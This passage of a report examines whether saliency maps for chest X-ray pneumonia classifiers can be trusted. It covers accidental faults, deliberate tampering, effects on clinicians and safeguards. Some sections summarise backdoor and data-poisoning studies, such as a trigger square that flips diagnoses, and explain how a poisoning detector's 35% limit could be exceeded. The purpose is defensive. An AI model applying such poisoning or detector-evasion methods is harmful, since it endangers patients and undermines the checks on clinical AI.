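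Changing the scale of an image's pixel values can alter a map while leaving the model's scores exactly the same. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks that recognised handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same images on a scale from −1 to 0. A constant inside the second network offset the difference, so the two had identical outputs and input gradients. Their Integrated Gradients maps still differed if the baseline was zero, because zero is black on the first scale and white on the second.

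A pixel might have the value 0.8 on the first scale and −0.2 on the second, in a network simple enough that its gradient is always 2. With a baseline of zero, the map value is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on the first scale and −0.2 × 2 = −0.4 on the second. If the baseline is instead the darkest value on each scale (0 and −1), the map values are (0.8 − 0) × 2 and (−0.2 + 1) × 2, which both equal 1.6. Kindermans and colleagues also found that the maps agreed when the baseline was black. A developer who changed the pixel scale and adjusted the model to match, but did not update the baseline, would therefore alter the maps without changing the model's scores.

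Another error could occur in any system that processes each X-ray twice, once as it is and once mirrored. Chapagai and colleagues averaged the two predictions, and they flipped the mirrored image's map back before averaging the two maps. If software left out that flip, the scores would not change, but a pneumonia in the left lung would produce heat on both sides of the map.

Marks on the image may also change the map. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tested explanations that locate named features, such as blood vessels, in eye photographs instead of producing one map for a diagnosis. Adding a date barely changed the areas highlighted for disease on four datasets (an overlap of at least 0.98 out of 1), but adding a hospital logo reduced the overlap for blood vessels to between 0.25 and 0.43 in some tests. Chest X-rays often carry text too, but these results don't transfer directly to saliency maps, and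 they don't show that the diagnosis stayed the same.

A correctly computed map can look different under different display settings. If a map's four cells have the values 4, 3, 1 and 0, software that colours only cells above 80% of the maximum will colour one cell. Lowering the limit to 50% colours two, and lowering it to 20% colours three. The doctor in Singapore who could not make a decision from a map that lit up in many places might have found the same map clearer with a higher limit. The colours themselves are a separate choice. Zhang and colleagues chose their own for the prototype's maps, and the review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that colour palettes affect how usable clinicians find an explanation.

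Developers can also make maps more convincing without meaning to deceive anyone, by trying several methods and keeping the one that looks most sensible. In Arun and colleagues' pneumonia data, that method would have been XRAI, which matched the radiologists' boxes best but failed the randomisation test. Replacing Grad-CAM with XRAI would make the overlays look better without changing the AUROC.

Developers, suppliers and hospital IT staff can cause any of these accidents during routine work, without special access. The accidents tend to affect every map, or every map from one scanner, so people are more likely to notice them than if they affected only a few patients.

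### Changes made on purpose

Someone who wanted to falsify a map would need access to the X-rays, the model or the display. Changing the X-rays requires write access to the hospital's archive or to images on their way to the model. Changing the model requires a role in building, supplying or updating it. Changing the display requires control of the viewing software or the stored overlays, but no knowledge of how the classifier works.

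Keeping a model's design secret offers limited protection, since Zhang and colleagues affected the prototype's predictions without knowing its design. They did not show that an outsider could change its maps the same way. In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2020) found that altering a chest X-ray model itself can make it show misleading maps on certain images. On ordinary images, the altered model's average AUROC over 14 findings was 0.822 to 0.837, compared with 0.837 for the original model.

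This kind of access is plausible. *AI Driven Radiology Faces Cybersecurity Risks* describes hospital networks that connect many systems, often with outdated software, and refers to real incidents in which one compromised workstation led to a system-wide failure. Those incidents disrupted services but did not involve saliency maps. In a talk reported by MedicalExpo, Renato Cuocolo described a future form of extortion in which attackers would corrupt images in a hospital's archives and demand payment to reveal which ones it could still trust.

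None of these studies or articles describes a clinical case of someone deliberately altering a saliency map. Laboratory experiments provide evidence that it can be done, and attacks on other systems suggest that it could happen in a hospital. The lack of known cases is slightly reassuring at most, because a hospital that monitors only detection performance would have no reason to notice one.

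## What misleading maps would do to diagnosis and trust

No published experiment appears to have measured how deliberately altered maps affect clinicians' diagnoses. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two radiologists looked for altered X-rays but did not see the maps. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment with heat maps that overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the evidence behind a simulated AI's decisions, but its participants predicted how the AI would classify time-series plots rather than diagnosing patients.

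The mammography experiment described earlier comes closest to testing altered maps. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, told 92 radiologists that a real AI would help them, but the researchers chose the suggestions themselves, making 8 of the 30 wrong, and a senior radiologist drew the heat maps by hand. The participants were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong, and access to a heat map made no significant difference to their errors. The maps marked the area that the senior radiologist thought most suspicious, so they were artificial but not designed to mislead. The effect of altered maps therefore has to be inferred from studies of unaltered maps, hand-drawn marks and wrong advice.

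### A hidden shortcut passes the audit

Model B, the toy classifier described earlier, gives a high pneumonia score to any X-ray with a metal marker in the corner. Accurate maps would highlight the corner. If altered maps highlighted the lower lungs instead, an auditor could inspect several hundred of them and see only what a sound model would produce. The model's AUROC of 1 on the training hospital's patients would also give the auditor no reason to look further.

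Suppose the auditor approves the model for a hospital that puts the marker on half its X-rays regardless of diagnosis. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have pneumonia. The model flags 25 of them, misses the other 25, and also flags 475 patients without the disease. Staff would soon notice so many false flags. A subtler shortcut could go unnoticed for longer, like the one Zech and colleagues produced by making pneumonia much more common at one hospital than at the other. That network did well at the hospitals that supplied its training data but poorly in Indiana.

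Little evidence exists on how auditors use maps. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, unaltered maps lowered the median recommendation for a flawed classifier from 4 to 3 out of 5, so maps altered to hide the flaw would presumably raise it back to about 4. Kayser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants also judged whether algorithms were ready for use. They class it as a study of preferences and warn that people's preferences don't reflect how well they can predict what a model will do.

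### A false flag comes with a convincing map

A patient with heart failure arrives breathless, and the X-ray shows white areas at the base of both lungs, caused by fluid. The model flags pneumonia because the name of the intensive care unit is printed on the X-ray. An accurate saliency map would mark the printed name, but an altered one marks the base of the right lung. Because that area really is white, the doctor accepts the diagnosis, prescribes antibiotics and delays treating the heart.

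In a similar case from the ChestAId experiment, the patient had pulmonary oedema, but some doctors saw advice that suggested pneumonia in the left lower lobe, with a box drawn by a radiologist to support it. Only 4 of 24 made the right diagnosis, compared with 71 of 72 who saw correct advice with a box. When the wrong advice came with an example image instead of a box, 6 of 30 were right. The advice itself therefore seems to have caused most of the errors.

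Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found no sign that marking the image with a box makes wrong advice more persuasive. The analysis covered five radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first alone and then with a sham AI that was wrong about 12 patients, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. When the AI called a healthy patient's X-ray abnormal, the radiologists recommended a scan 86.0% of the time without a box and 80.5% with one, compared with 51.4% when they worked alone.

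The difference between 86.0% and 80.5% was not significant, and only eight X-rays had this kind of error. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had read every X-ray three times. Wrong advice clearly does harm, but a convincing mark might increase or reduce that harm.

A convincing map also doesn't seem to make readers more careful. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, participants took 39.6 seconds per X-ray with a map and 36.0 seconds without an explanation. The amount of correct information in the explanation did not significantly affect their speed.

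### A correct flag comes with an odd map

Another patient has a fever, a cough and a faint opacity behind the heart. The model detects the opacity and correctly flags pneumonia, but an altered map highlights the right shoulder. The doctor concludes that the model has made a mistake and sends the patient home without antibiotics.

The evidence for this harm is more direct, because poor maps lowered accuracy in Kayser and colleagues' "confusing" cases, where the AI was right. Off-target maps can also make clinicians distrust a whole system. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) reports that seven radiologists who reviewed maps for a muscle-disease model complained that the maps highlighted broad areas and the wrong places. Five of them said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust.

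Rejecting advice is risky when the AI is usually right. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment, 73% of the AI's suggestions were correct, and when radiologists disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time.

The mix of correct and false flags partly determines whether altered maps cause more false acceptances or more false rejections. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model raised 44 correct flags and 95 false ones. If convincing maps led doctors to accept another 10% of the false flags, nine or ten more patients would get a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia. If odd maps led them to reject another 10% of the correct flags, four or five more cases would go untreated. The false rejections could still do more harm, since untreated pneumonia is usually more dangerous than an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

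### The diagnosis is right but the doctor examines the wrong region

In a fourth patient, pneumonia at the base of the left lung has caused fluid to collect around that lung. The model correctly flags pneumonia, but the altered map highlights the right lung. The doctor accepts the diagnosis and prescribes suitable antibiotics, but studies the right side closely and overlooks the fluid on the left, which needs draining.

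A reader study that scores only the diagnosis would count this as a success. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that when a radiologist correctly called for a scan, they couldn't be certain the radiologist had looked at the right spot. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues warn that heat maps accompanying wrong suggestions may draw attention away from important areas. The radiologists in that study opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where it was available, and the most common sequence was to view it before the AI's suggestion. A map seen that early could influence where a doctor looks first, but nobody has measured how often this leads to a missed finding.

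### What else the clinician knows

A misleading map could harm diagnosis even when clinicians also have the X-ray itself, the patient's history and laboratory results. Participants in the University of Michigan experiment had all of this information, and biased predictions still lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Doctors in the ChestAId experiment had a short history and could open the full X-ray, yet most made the wrong diagnosis when the AI wrongly suggested pneumonia.

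Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises another mammography experiment, in which 27 radiologists saw deliberately wrong AI ratings on 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

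Using the other evidence also takes time. Participants in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study spent an average of 89 seconds on cases where they viewed a wrong suggestion and still made the right decision, compared with 79 seconds overall. A doctor in a busy emergency department may not have the extra time.

Experiments may overstate the harm because participants know that no patient will suffer. In the emergency department that Ud Din and colleagues describe, doctors did not change their diagnoses in response to the AI. But responsibility can also make doctors defer more to the AI. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, radiologists followed the AI's false alarms 86.0% of the time when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's results on file and 80.5% when they believed it would delete them. A stored map that seems to support the AI might make disagreeing even harder to justify.

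In a hospital, more evidence arrives over several days, and doctors often correct an early mistake, as they did in Hannover. This later evidence protects patients best against a false positive. It helps less if the doctor has already sent the patient home. A blood test also can't show which lung to examine.

### Harm at the audit compared with harm at the bedside

The Michigan experiment allows a rough estimate of what clinicians lose when an altered map hides a model's bias. If the altered map only removes the warning that unaltered maps gave, clinicians may lose the 2.3 points that those maps added on biased predictions. The confidence interval includes zero and extends to a loss of 7.2 points.

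An altered map might also persuade clinicians to accept wrong advice. Kayser and colleagues' participants lost 4.9 points when the quality of the map didn't match that of the advice. Adding this to the 2.3 points gives a loss of about 7 points, though the two figures come from different readers and tasks, and the 4.9 includes cases where the advice was right.

Approving a biased model exposes patients to its biased advice, which lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points even without a map. If the auditor had rejected the model, clinicians would have worked unaided and avoided this loss. The harm from altering maps at the audit therefore depends on how often honest maps would have led the auditor to reject the model. If that is more than about one time in five, hiding the shortcut does more harm at the audit than at the bedside, where the estimated loss is about 2.3 points, or a fifth of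 11.3. If the bedside loss is instead 7.2 points, the top of its confidence interval, the threshold rises to nearly two times in three.

An auditor would plausibly do better than one in five. Auditors compare hundreds of maps and can ask radiographers about a suspicious pattern, while each clinician in the experiment saw only three biased predictions. Altered maps therefore probably do the most harm when experts rely on them to approve a model.

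There are two objections to this conclusion, and both imply that a smaller share of rejections depends on the maps. First, a competent audit includes editing tests and external validation, which can expose a shortcut whatever the maps look like, so an auditor who relies on those tests loses little when the maps are false. Second, the dog-breed experiment suggests that people may not reject a flawed model even when accurate maps reveal the flaw.

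The bedside estimate could also be too low. The Michigan clinicians may have gained little from unaltered maps because they didn't know how to interpret them. Trained clinicians might be better protected by unaltered maps, and so lose more when somebody alters them. If a software update damages the maps of a sound model after approval, all the harm occurs at the bedside.

### When the advice gets worse but still looks convincing

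Altered maps can also do harm by hiding a decline in the quality of the AI's advice. The ChestAId results give a sense of how much this could matter. Doctors who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time when the advice was correct and 23.6% when it was wrong. If p is the share of advice that is correct, their expected accuracy is

accuracy = 0.928p + 0.236(1 − p)

When the AI is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), the formula gives an accuracy of 0.835 + 0.024, or about 86%. If the shortcut stops working because the hospital replaces its scanners, and p falls to 0.7, accuracy drops to 0.650 + 0.071, or about 72%. That is about 14 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients.

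The calculation assumes that the explanations remain as persuasive as the boxes were and that doctors don't become more cautious as errors accumulate. It also assumes that the new errors are as hard to catch as those in the experiment and that computed maps affect doctors as the hand-drawn boxes did. If doctors noticed the decline and checked the advice more carefully, accuracy would fall less.

The worse advice, rather than the boxes, accounts for most of the drop. For doctors shown example images instead of boxes (accuracies of 85.3% and 26.1%), the same change in p lowers expected accuracy from about 79% to 68%. Expected accuracy is higher with boxes at both values of p, but it falls about 2 points more when the AI deteriorates.

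The ChestAId experiment did not measure how accurate doctors are without the AI, so it cannot show whether they would be better off without it. If they were right 80% of the time alone, the advice would help only if p were above about 0.82. If p were 0.7, they would do better to ignore the advice, but they would have no reason to if the maps were convincing.

### Calibrated trust and how clinicians lose it

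*From resistance to reliance* describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects another party to behave well. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. A clinician with calibrated trust relies on an AI more for the kinds of patients it is usually right about and less for those it often gets wrong. This is different from the calibration of a model's scores, described earlier.

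An altered map can disrupt calibration by removing a useful cue. Suppose 80 of 100 flags come with heat on the lung, and 72 of those are correct, while the other 20 have heat elsewhere, and only 6 of those are correct. A doctor who accepts the first group and rejects the second makes 72 + 14 = 86 correct decisions. If altered maps put heat on the lung in every case, the doctor accepts all 100 flags and makes only 78 correct decisions. This loss occurs only if the honest maps contain such a cue. In Chapagai and colleagues' data, the concentration of heat on the chest was almost useless for telling correct flags from false ones, so clinicians relying on that cue would have lost little if it were removed.

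Clinicians can also sense that advice is poor and follow it anyway. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 written cases each. Each case came with an AI recommendation, which was wrong in 11 of them. Participants gave the wrong recommendations lower trust ratings but still accepted half of them, and they rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may be slightly higher.

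After each case, participants learned whether the AI's recommendation had been right. The AI was wrong more often than right, but their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the whole series. Trust declined in one of the two sets of cases but not in the other, which had different patients and a time limit.

Other evidence suggests that trust can fall much faster. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, cite two studies in which trust collapsed after errors even though the system was performing within expected bounds. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds that a wrong recommendation or a misleading visual explanation often erodes confidence quickly. Outside medicine, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that five answers with misleading confidence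 levels were enough to affect users' long-term trust.

None of these studies tested what happens when clinicians learn that somebody has altered their maps. The effect could be worse than that of an ordinary wrong diagnosis, which concerns one patient, because a falsified map gives a doctor reason to doubt every map the system has produced, including those that helped with earlier patients.

Distrust may also spread to sound tools. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites research showing that people generalise from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people. However, when an AI gave misleading answers only about mathematics or only about trivia, users'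 trust differed between the two subjects, so they could partly confine their distrust. These experiments did not focus on clinicians, who may know more about how their tools differ.

In the Michigan study, a sound model with maps raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points, while a biased one with maps lowered it by 9.1. These results suggest that if such distrust led clinicians to reject all AI advice, their accuracy would improve only if more than about a third of that advice came from biased models.

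## Safeguards for developers, hospitals and regulators

Misleading maps probably do the most harm when experts rely on them to approve a model, so the first safeguards should come before a hospital buys it. Later checks are also necessary, because a bad update can make a sound model produce false maps, and someone can tamper with the X-rays or the display without changing the model.

### Before purchase

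A hospital should ask the supplier which hospitals provided the training images, who labelled them, who has modified the network since, and which version the regulator reviewed. The answers can reveal an obvious way for the network to learn a shortcut, such as positive and negative X-rays coming from different sources. They also identify a version to compare with later. They don't reveal tampering that the supplier hasn't noticed.

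Attackers can tamper with the training data by adding a small mark, called a trigger, to some images and changing their labels. The network then gives the attacker's chosen answer for any image with the mark and behaves normally on the rest. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and an ordinary accuracy test won't expose it. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested a way to find the marked images, using 4,708 chest X-rays shrunk to 28×28 pixels. Tamang put a white square 3 pixels wide near the corner of some pneumonia X-rays and relabelled them as normal. When 1% of the training set had the square, the networks classified as normal 98.9% of new pneumonia X-rays that had it. Their accuracy on unmarked X-rays was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for networks trained on clean data.

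Tamang combined two existing detectors that examine the trained network's internal responses to each training image. Spectral signature analysis finds the direction in which the responses within a class vary most and ranks the images by how far they lie along it. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it makes up at most 35% of the class. The combined score separated marked from clean X-rays with an AUROC of at least 0.996 when 1%, 5% or 10% of the images carried the square. The AUROC of spectral analysis alone fell from 0.986 to 0.894 as that share rose. Clustering alone found at least 99.5% of the marked X-rays on average, so the study does not show that the combination is better than clustering alone.

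Both detectors failed on a set of everyday photographs when 10% carried the square. Clustering flagged nothing and spectral analysis had an AUROC of 0.545, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang's likely explanation for the clustering failure is the 35% limit. If the target class makes up a share q of the dataset and the attacker moves a further share p into it, then

share of the class that is marked = p / (q + p)

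For the photographs this is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 50%, which is over the limit. For the X-rays it was 28%, but by the same formula, an attacker who marked about 14% of the X-rays would exceed the limit too.

The method needs the full training set and access to the network's internals, so a supplier can use it but most hospitals can't. Tamang tested only altered predictions and made no saliency maps. The method would also miss a network that someone altered after training to falsify its maps, because the original training images would contain nothing unusual.

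Developers can also train networks whose maps are harder to alter. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, fine-tuned networks to keep the same prediction when an image changed in directions with low importance in the explanation. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, trained networks to widen the gap in importance between the top-ranked features and the rest. Both groups tested their defences on altered explanations, but not on X-rays.

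Tang and colleagues' method kept the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings at 0.69 under the largest alterations to small pictures of clothing, compared with 0.54 for an earlier defence. On handwritten digits, 59% of an ordinary network's 50 most important pixels stayed in the top 50 after an attack, compared with 86% for a network trained by Chen and colleagues' method. Such results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. On one set of graph data, an undefended network kept 81% of its top features under one attack but only 46% under another. A supplier who claims its maps are stable should therefore name the attack it used. A stable map can still be unfaithful, because it can highlight the wrong area every time.

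External validation and the editing tests can expose a shortcut even if altered maps hide it, but they can't reveal altered maps on a model that detects pneumonia correctly. To find those, the hospital or an independent laboratory has to test the maps directly. The randomisation test detects a method whose maps don't depend on what the network learned, but it can miss maps that someone has falsified only for certain patients.

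A more direct test is to cover the area that the map highlights and score the X-ray again. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 and the map highlights the lower right lung. If covering that area leaves the score at 0.9 but covering a corner of the image lowers it to 0.1, the map has highlighted the wrong area. The tester should repeat this on many X-rays, covering random patches as a control. Like occlusion, the test can make a faithful map look wrong if the X-ray shows two opacities and either one is enough for a high score.

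The supplier should also report how much the maps and the scores each change when the X-ray changes slightly, not just the correlation between the two.

Agreement between several map methods is weak evidence that any of them is right. Many methods use the same gradients or feature maps, so one fault can affect them all. Zhang and colleagues were also able to alter the maps from all seven methods they tested. Disagreement is weak evidence of tampering, since maps from different methods often differ even when nobody has altered them.

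### At installation

The hospital needs to confirm that it has received the model the testers approved. The supplier can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of a file, and send it separately from the model. The hospital then computes the hash of the file it received and compares the two. A digital signature also shows who issued the file. These checks catch a damaged or substituted model, but not one that was already faulty when the testers approved it.

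The hash should cover the surrounding software as well as the network's weights, since changes in that software can alter the scores or the maps. The hospital should also record the colour limits and the versions of the software that prepares the X-ray, computes the map and draws the overlay.

The next step is to choose the threshold again on local patients, since a model using another hospital's threshold can miss nearly every case. The sample has to be large enough to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a model detects 45 of 50 local pneumonia cases, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. If it detects 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. Choosing a new threshold corrects a shift in the scores but does not test the maps.

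Someone other than the supplier should check the maps by recomputing them for a fixed reference set of X-rays, using separate software on a separate machine. They should compare the value in each cell with the supplier's, before any smoothing or colouring, because comparing only the totals would miss evidence that has moved from one cell to another.

Recomputing the maps catches faults in the map software or the display, such as a missing flip or a swapped overlay. It misses any alteration in the network or the X-rays, because the independent software would reproduce the same misleading map. It also needs access to the network's inner layers, which some suppliers refuse to give. If the product accepts edited X-rays, the hospital can use occlusion instead. At 362 runs per X-ray, a reference set of 200 would take 72,400 runs, which is practical for an occasional check but not for every patient.

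A reference set can miss alterations that affect few X-rays, especially if the set is small. If an alteration affects a share f of X-rays and the set contains n random X-rays, the chance of missing it is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 200 X-rays, that chance is about 13% for an alteration that affects 1% of X-rays and about 82% for one that affects 0.1%. The reference set is therefore good for detecting a bad update, which usually affects every map, but poor for detecting someone who targets a few patients.

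### While the system is in use

The best protection for an X-ray on its way to the model is a digital signature that the scanner or archive attaches when it stores the image. Before scoring the X-ray, the system checks the signature and rejects the image if any pixel has changed. This works whether the change affects the score, the saliency map or neither. It fails if someone alters the X-ray before it is signed or steals the signing key. Software that legitimately crops or brightens the image has to sign its own output.

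Many archives lack such signatures, so researchers have tried to detect tampering from the image alone. An attacker's changes to an X-ray are small and precise, so a little random noise disrupts them. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) used this in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, published in October. They scored each X-ray before and after adding noise, repeated this eight times and took the median. They flagged an X-ray as altered if the prediction moved by more than twice the standard deviation of the changes in unaltered images.

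The images came from a public collection of 5,856 chest X-rays of children who were healthy or had pneumonia. The researchers trained three networks and altered the test images with four known attack methods. The table gives averages over the four methods.

| Network | Altered X-rays detected | Unaltered X-rays reported as altered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% | 2.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% | 3.7% |
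| ViT-B16, a transformer | 92.2% | 4.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 99.8% matches a result for brain MRI, not for chest X-rays. The figures in the table also exclude X-rays on which the attack failed. Including them lowered ResNet50V2 detection to 86.1%, although an alteration does less harm if it doesn't change the diagnosis.

False alarms would be a problem in practice. If 10 of 10,000 X-rays had been altered, the best of the three networks would flag about 10 correctly and about 250 wrongly. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska think an attack designed to evade their check is impossible to craft, but they didn't try to craft one.

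They show examples of heat maps that shifted after an attack, but their test detected attacks only by the change in the prediction after adding noise. An X-ray altered to move the map while keeping the same score would probably pass, because the noise would have no false prediction to undo. Comparing the maps before and after adding noise might catch it. Mild noise left the maps in the malaria study mostly unchanged, so a large shift could be a warning sign, but this still needs testing on altered maps.

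Hospitals should also monitor the model's scores and patients' outcomes. Tracking the share of X-rays flagged and the average confidence separately for each scanner and ward can reveal a new scanner or a failing threshold within days. Discharge diagnoses take longer to arrive but show whether the model was right. Staff must also review some unflagged patients to find missed cases. This monitoring won't detect a change that affects only the saliency maps.

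Enrichment, a simple measure of the maps, can fill part of that gap. It is of little use for identifying individual errors, but it might reveal a general fault. If the median enrichment has been 1.6 for months and drops to 1.0 after an update, something has probably gone wrong. Enrichment would miss heat that moved from one lung to the other.

The hospital should run the reference set again after every update. If only the surrounding software has changed, the scores and maps should match the old ones apart from tiny rounding differences. If the supplier has retrained the network, the maps may change for legitimate reasons, so comparing them with the old ones can't show whether a change is an improvement or a fault. Someone then has to repeat the editing and randomisation tests. Keeping the previous version installed lets the hospital switch back while it investigates.

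### What to show the clinician

A system can require clinicians to record their own reading before it shows them the AI's advice. The reader studies described earlier did not randomly assign doctors to record a first reading or skip it, so they can't show whether this step reduces overreliance. A recorded first reading does make the AI's influence measurable, as in the experiment with neurosurgeons, because it can be compared with the final decision. The extra step takes time on every X-ray, and doctors may enter a careless first answer if they know they can revise it.

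Some evidence supports showing the model's confidence. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, high-confidence flags were correct more often, but many were still wrong. The ChestAId researchers also suspected that boxes shown with high-confidence advice sway doctors who aren't radiologists. A hospital should calibrate the confidence score on its own patients before displaying it as a probability.

Showing a saliency map with a written explanation seems safer than showing the text alone, because participants in Kayser and colleagues' study made fewer mistakes when they saw both and the AI was wrong. However, an altered map could make a wrong description more convincing.

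The remaining option is to show clinicians no map. Maps made little difference to accuracy in the Michigan experiment, so leaving them out would probably do little harm, and it would remove the risk of clinicians seeing altered ones. Clinicians would lose a feature that some doctors in Singapore found useful for locating an abnormality, but a box from a separate, clearly labelled pneumonia detector could show the location instead.

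In routine diagnosis, the more cautious default is not to show clinicians the classifier's saliency maps until a trial shows that the maps help. The trial should involve local clinicians and include some cases where the classifier's advice is wrong. Developers and auditors should still have the maps, because they can test whatever they notice in them.

### Models built to be interpretable

Another option is to replace a network that needs a saliency map with a model whose steps people can follow. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations added after training are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a complete and faithful one would make the original model interpretable. They favour interpretable models and, above all, verification, in which qualified experts test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.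 They accept that explanation tools are useful for finding faults in a model.

One design that fits chest X-rays is the concept bottleneck model. It first estimates named signs, then combines them with fixed weights. Suppose such a model computes a raw pneumonia score as

z = 2 × consolidation + 1 × air bronchogram − 1.5 × enlarged heart − 1

For a patient whose three signs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, z is 1.45, which converts to a final score of 0.81. If the radiologist sees no air bronchogram and sets that sign to 0, z drops to 0.65 and the score to 0.66. A patch of colour on a saliency map wouldn't allow the radiologist to find and correct a specific mistake like this.

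The second step can be inspected, but the first is usually still a neural network. Its "consolidation" score might depend on the ward's name printed in the corner of the image, so the developer has to check each sign's score for shortcuts. Training also needs labels for every sign, and a model limited to a short list of signs may miss other evidence.

This design doesn't rule out altered explanations either. If a false display showed 0.8 for consolidation and 1.0 for air bronchogram, z would still be 1.45. But an auditor could compare the displayed signs with the X-ray, because each sign has a medical meaning. The results for class activation maps showed that interpretability doesn't guarantee that a reader can spot a wrong diagnosis.

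### What the FDA asks

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses X-rays as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria that software for clinicians must meet to fall outside the device rules. Any software that processes or analyses a medical image fails the first criterion, and the FDA names computer-aided detection and diagnosis as examples. A pneumonia classifier is therefore a device, however well it explains its output.

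The fourth criterion is a test software must meet to avoid device status, and it doesn't oblige developers of X-ray classifiers to explain their outputs. It requires that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing the algorithm, its data and its validation in plain language, and by telling the clinician when a patient's inputs are missing or corrupted. In the same guidance, the FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and notes that it increases when decisions are urgent.

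A federal regulation on medical image analysers (21 CFR 892.2070) covers certain software that marks or highlights possible abnormalities. Manufacturers must show that the device improves readers' performance, and the labelling must describe the device's inputs, outputs, limitations and test results. A study of readers' performance would detect highlights that mislead doctors on average, but not whether a highlight marks the evidence the network used.

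The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) also makes broader draft recommendations on what manufacturers of AI devices should submit. It was still a draft in July 2026, marked as not for implementation. An FDA agenda lists the final version among its second-tier priorities, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

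The FDA's final guidance on updates is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). In such a plan, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. A hospital can ask whether the plan includes tests of the saliency maps, since an update could meet every performance target and still alter the maps.

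Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding cybersecurity requirements for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Manufacturers must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates and list the software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance adds nonbinding recommendations on protecting the integrity of code and data. These measures make it harder to replace a model or tamper with an overlay, but they don't test whether an unaltered map is faithful to the model.

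### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that supports diagnosis generally needs this assessment, so most pneumonia classifiers will count as high-risk. The Act also applies to suppliers outside the EU that sell there, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

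The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products under EU safety legislation. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists medical devices in this group, whose original date was 2 August 2027.

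The European Parliament gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for "stand-alone" high-risk systems. The term refers to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education, rather than to classifiers sold without hardware. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, generally until their design changes significantly. A classifier sold in 2027 could therefore stay outside these duties for some time after August 2028.

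When Articles 13 and 14 apply, Article 13 will require the system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 will require a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available.

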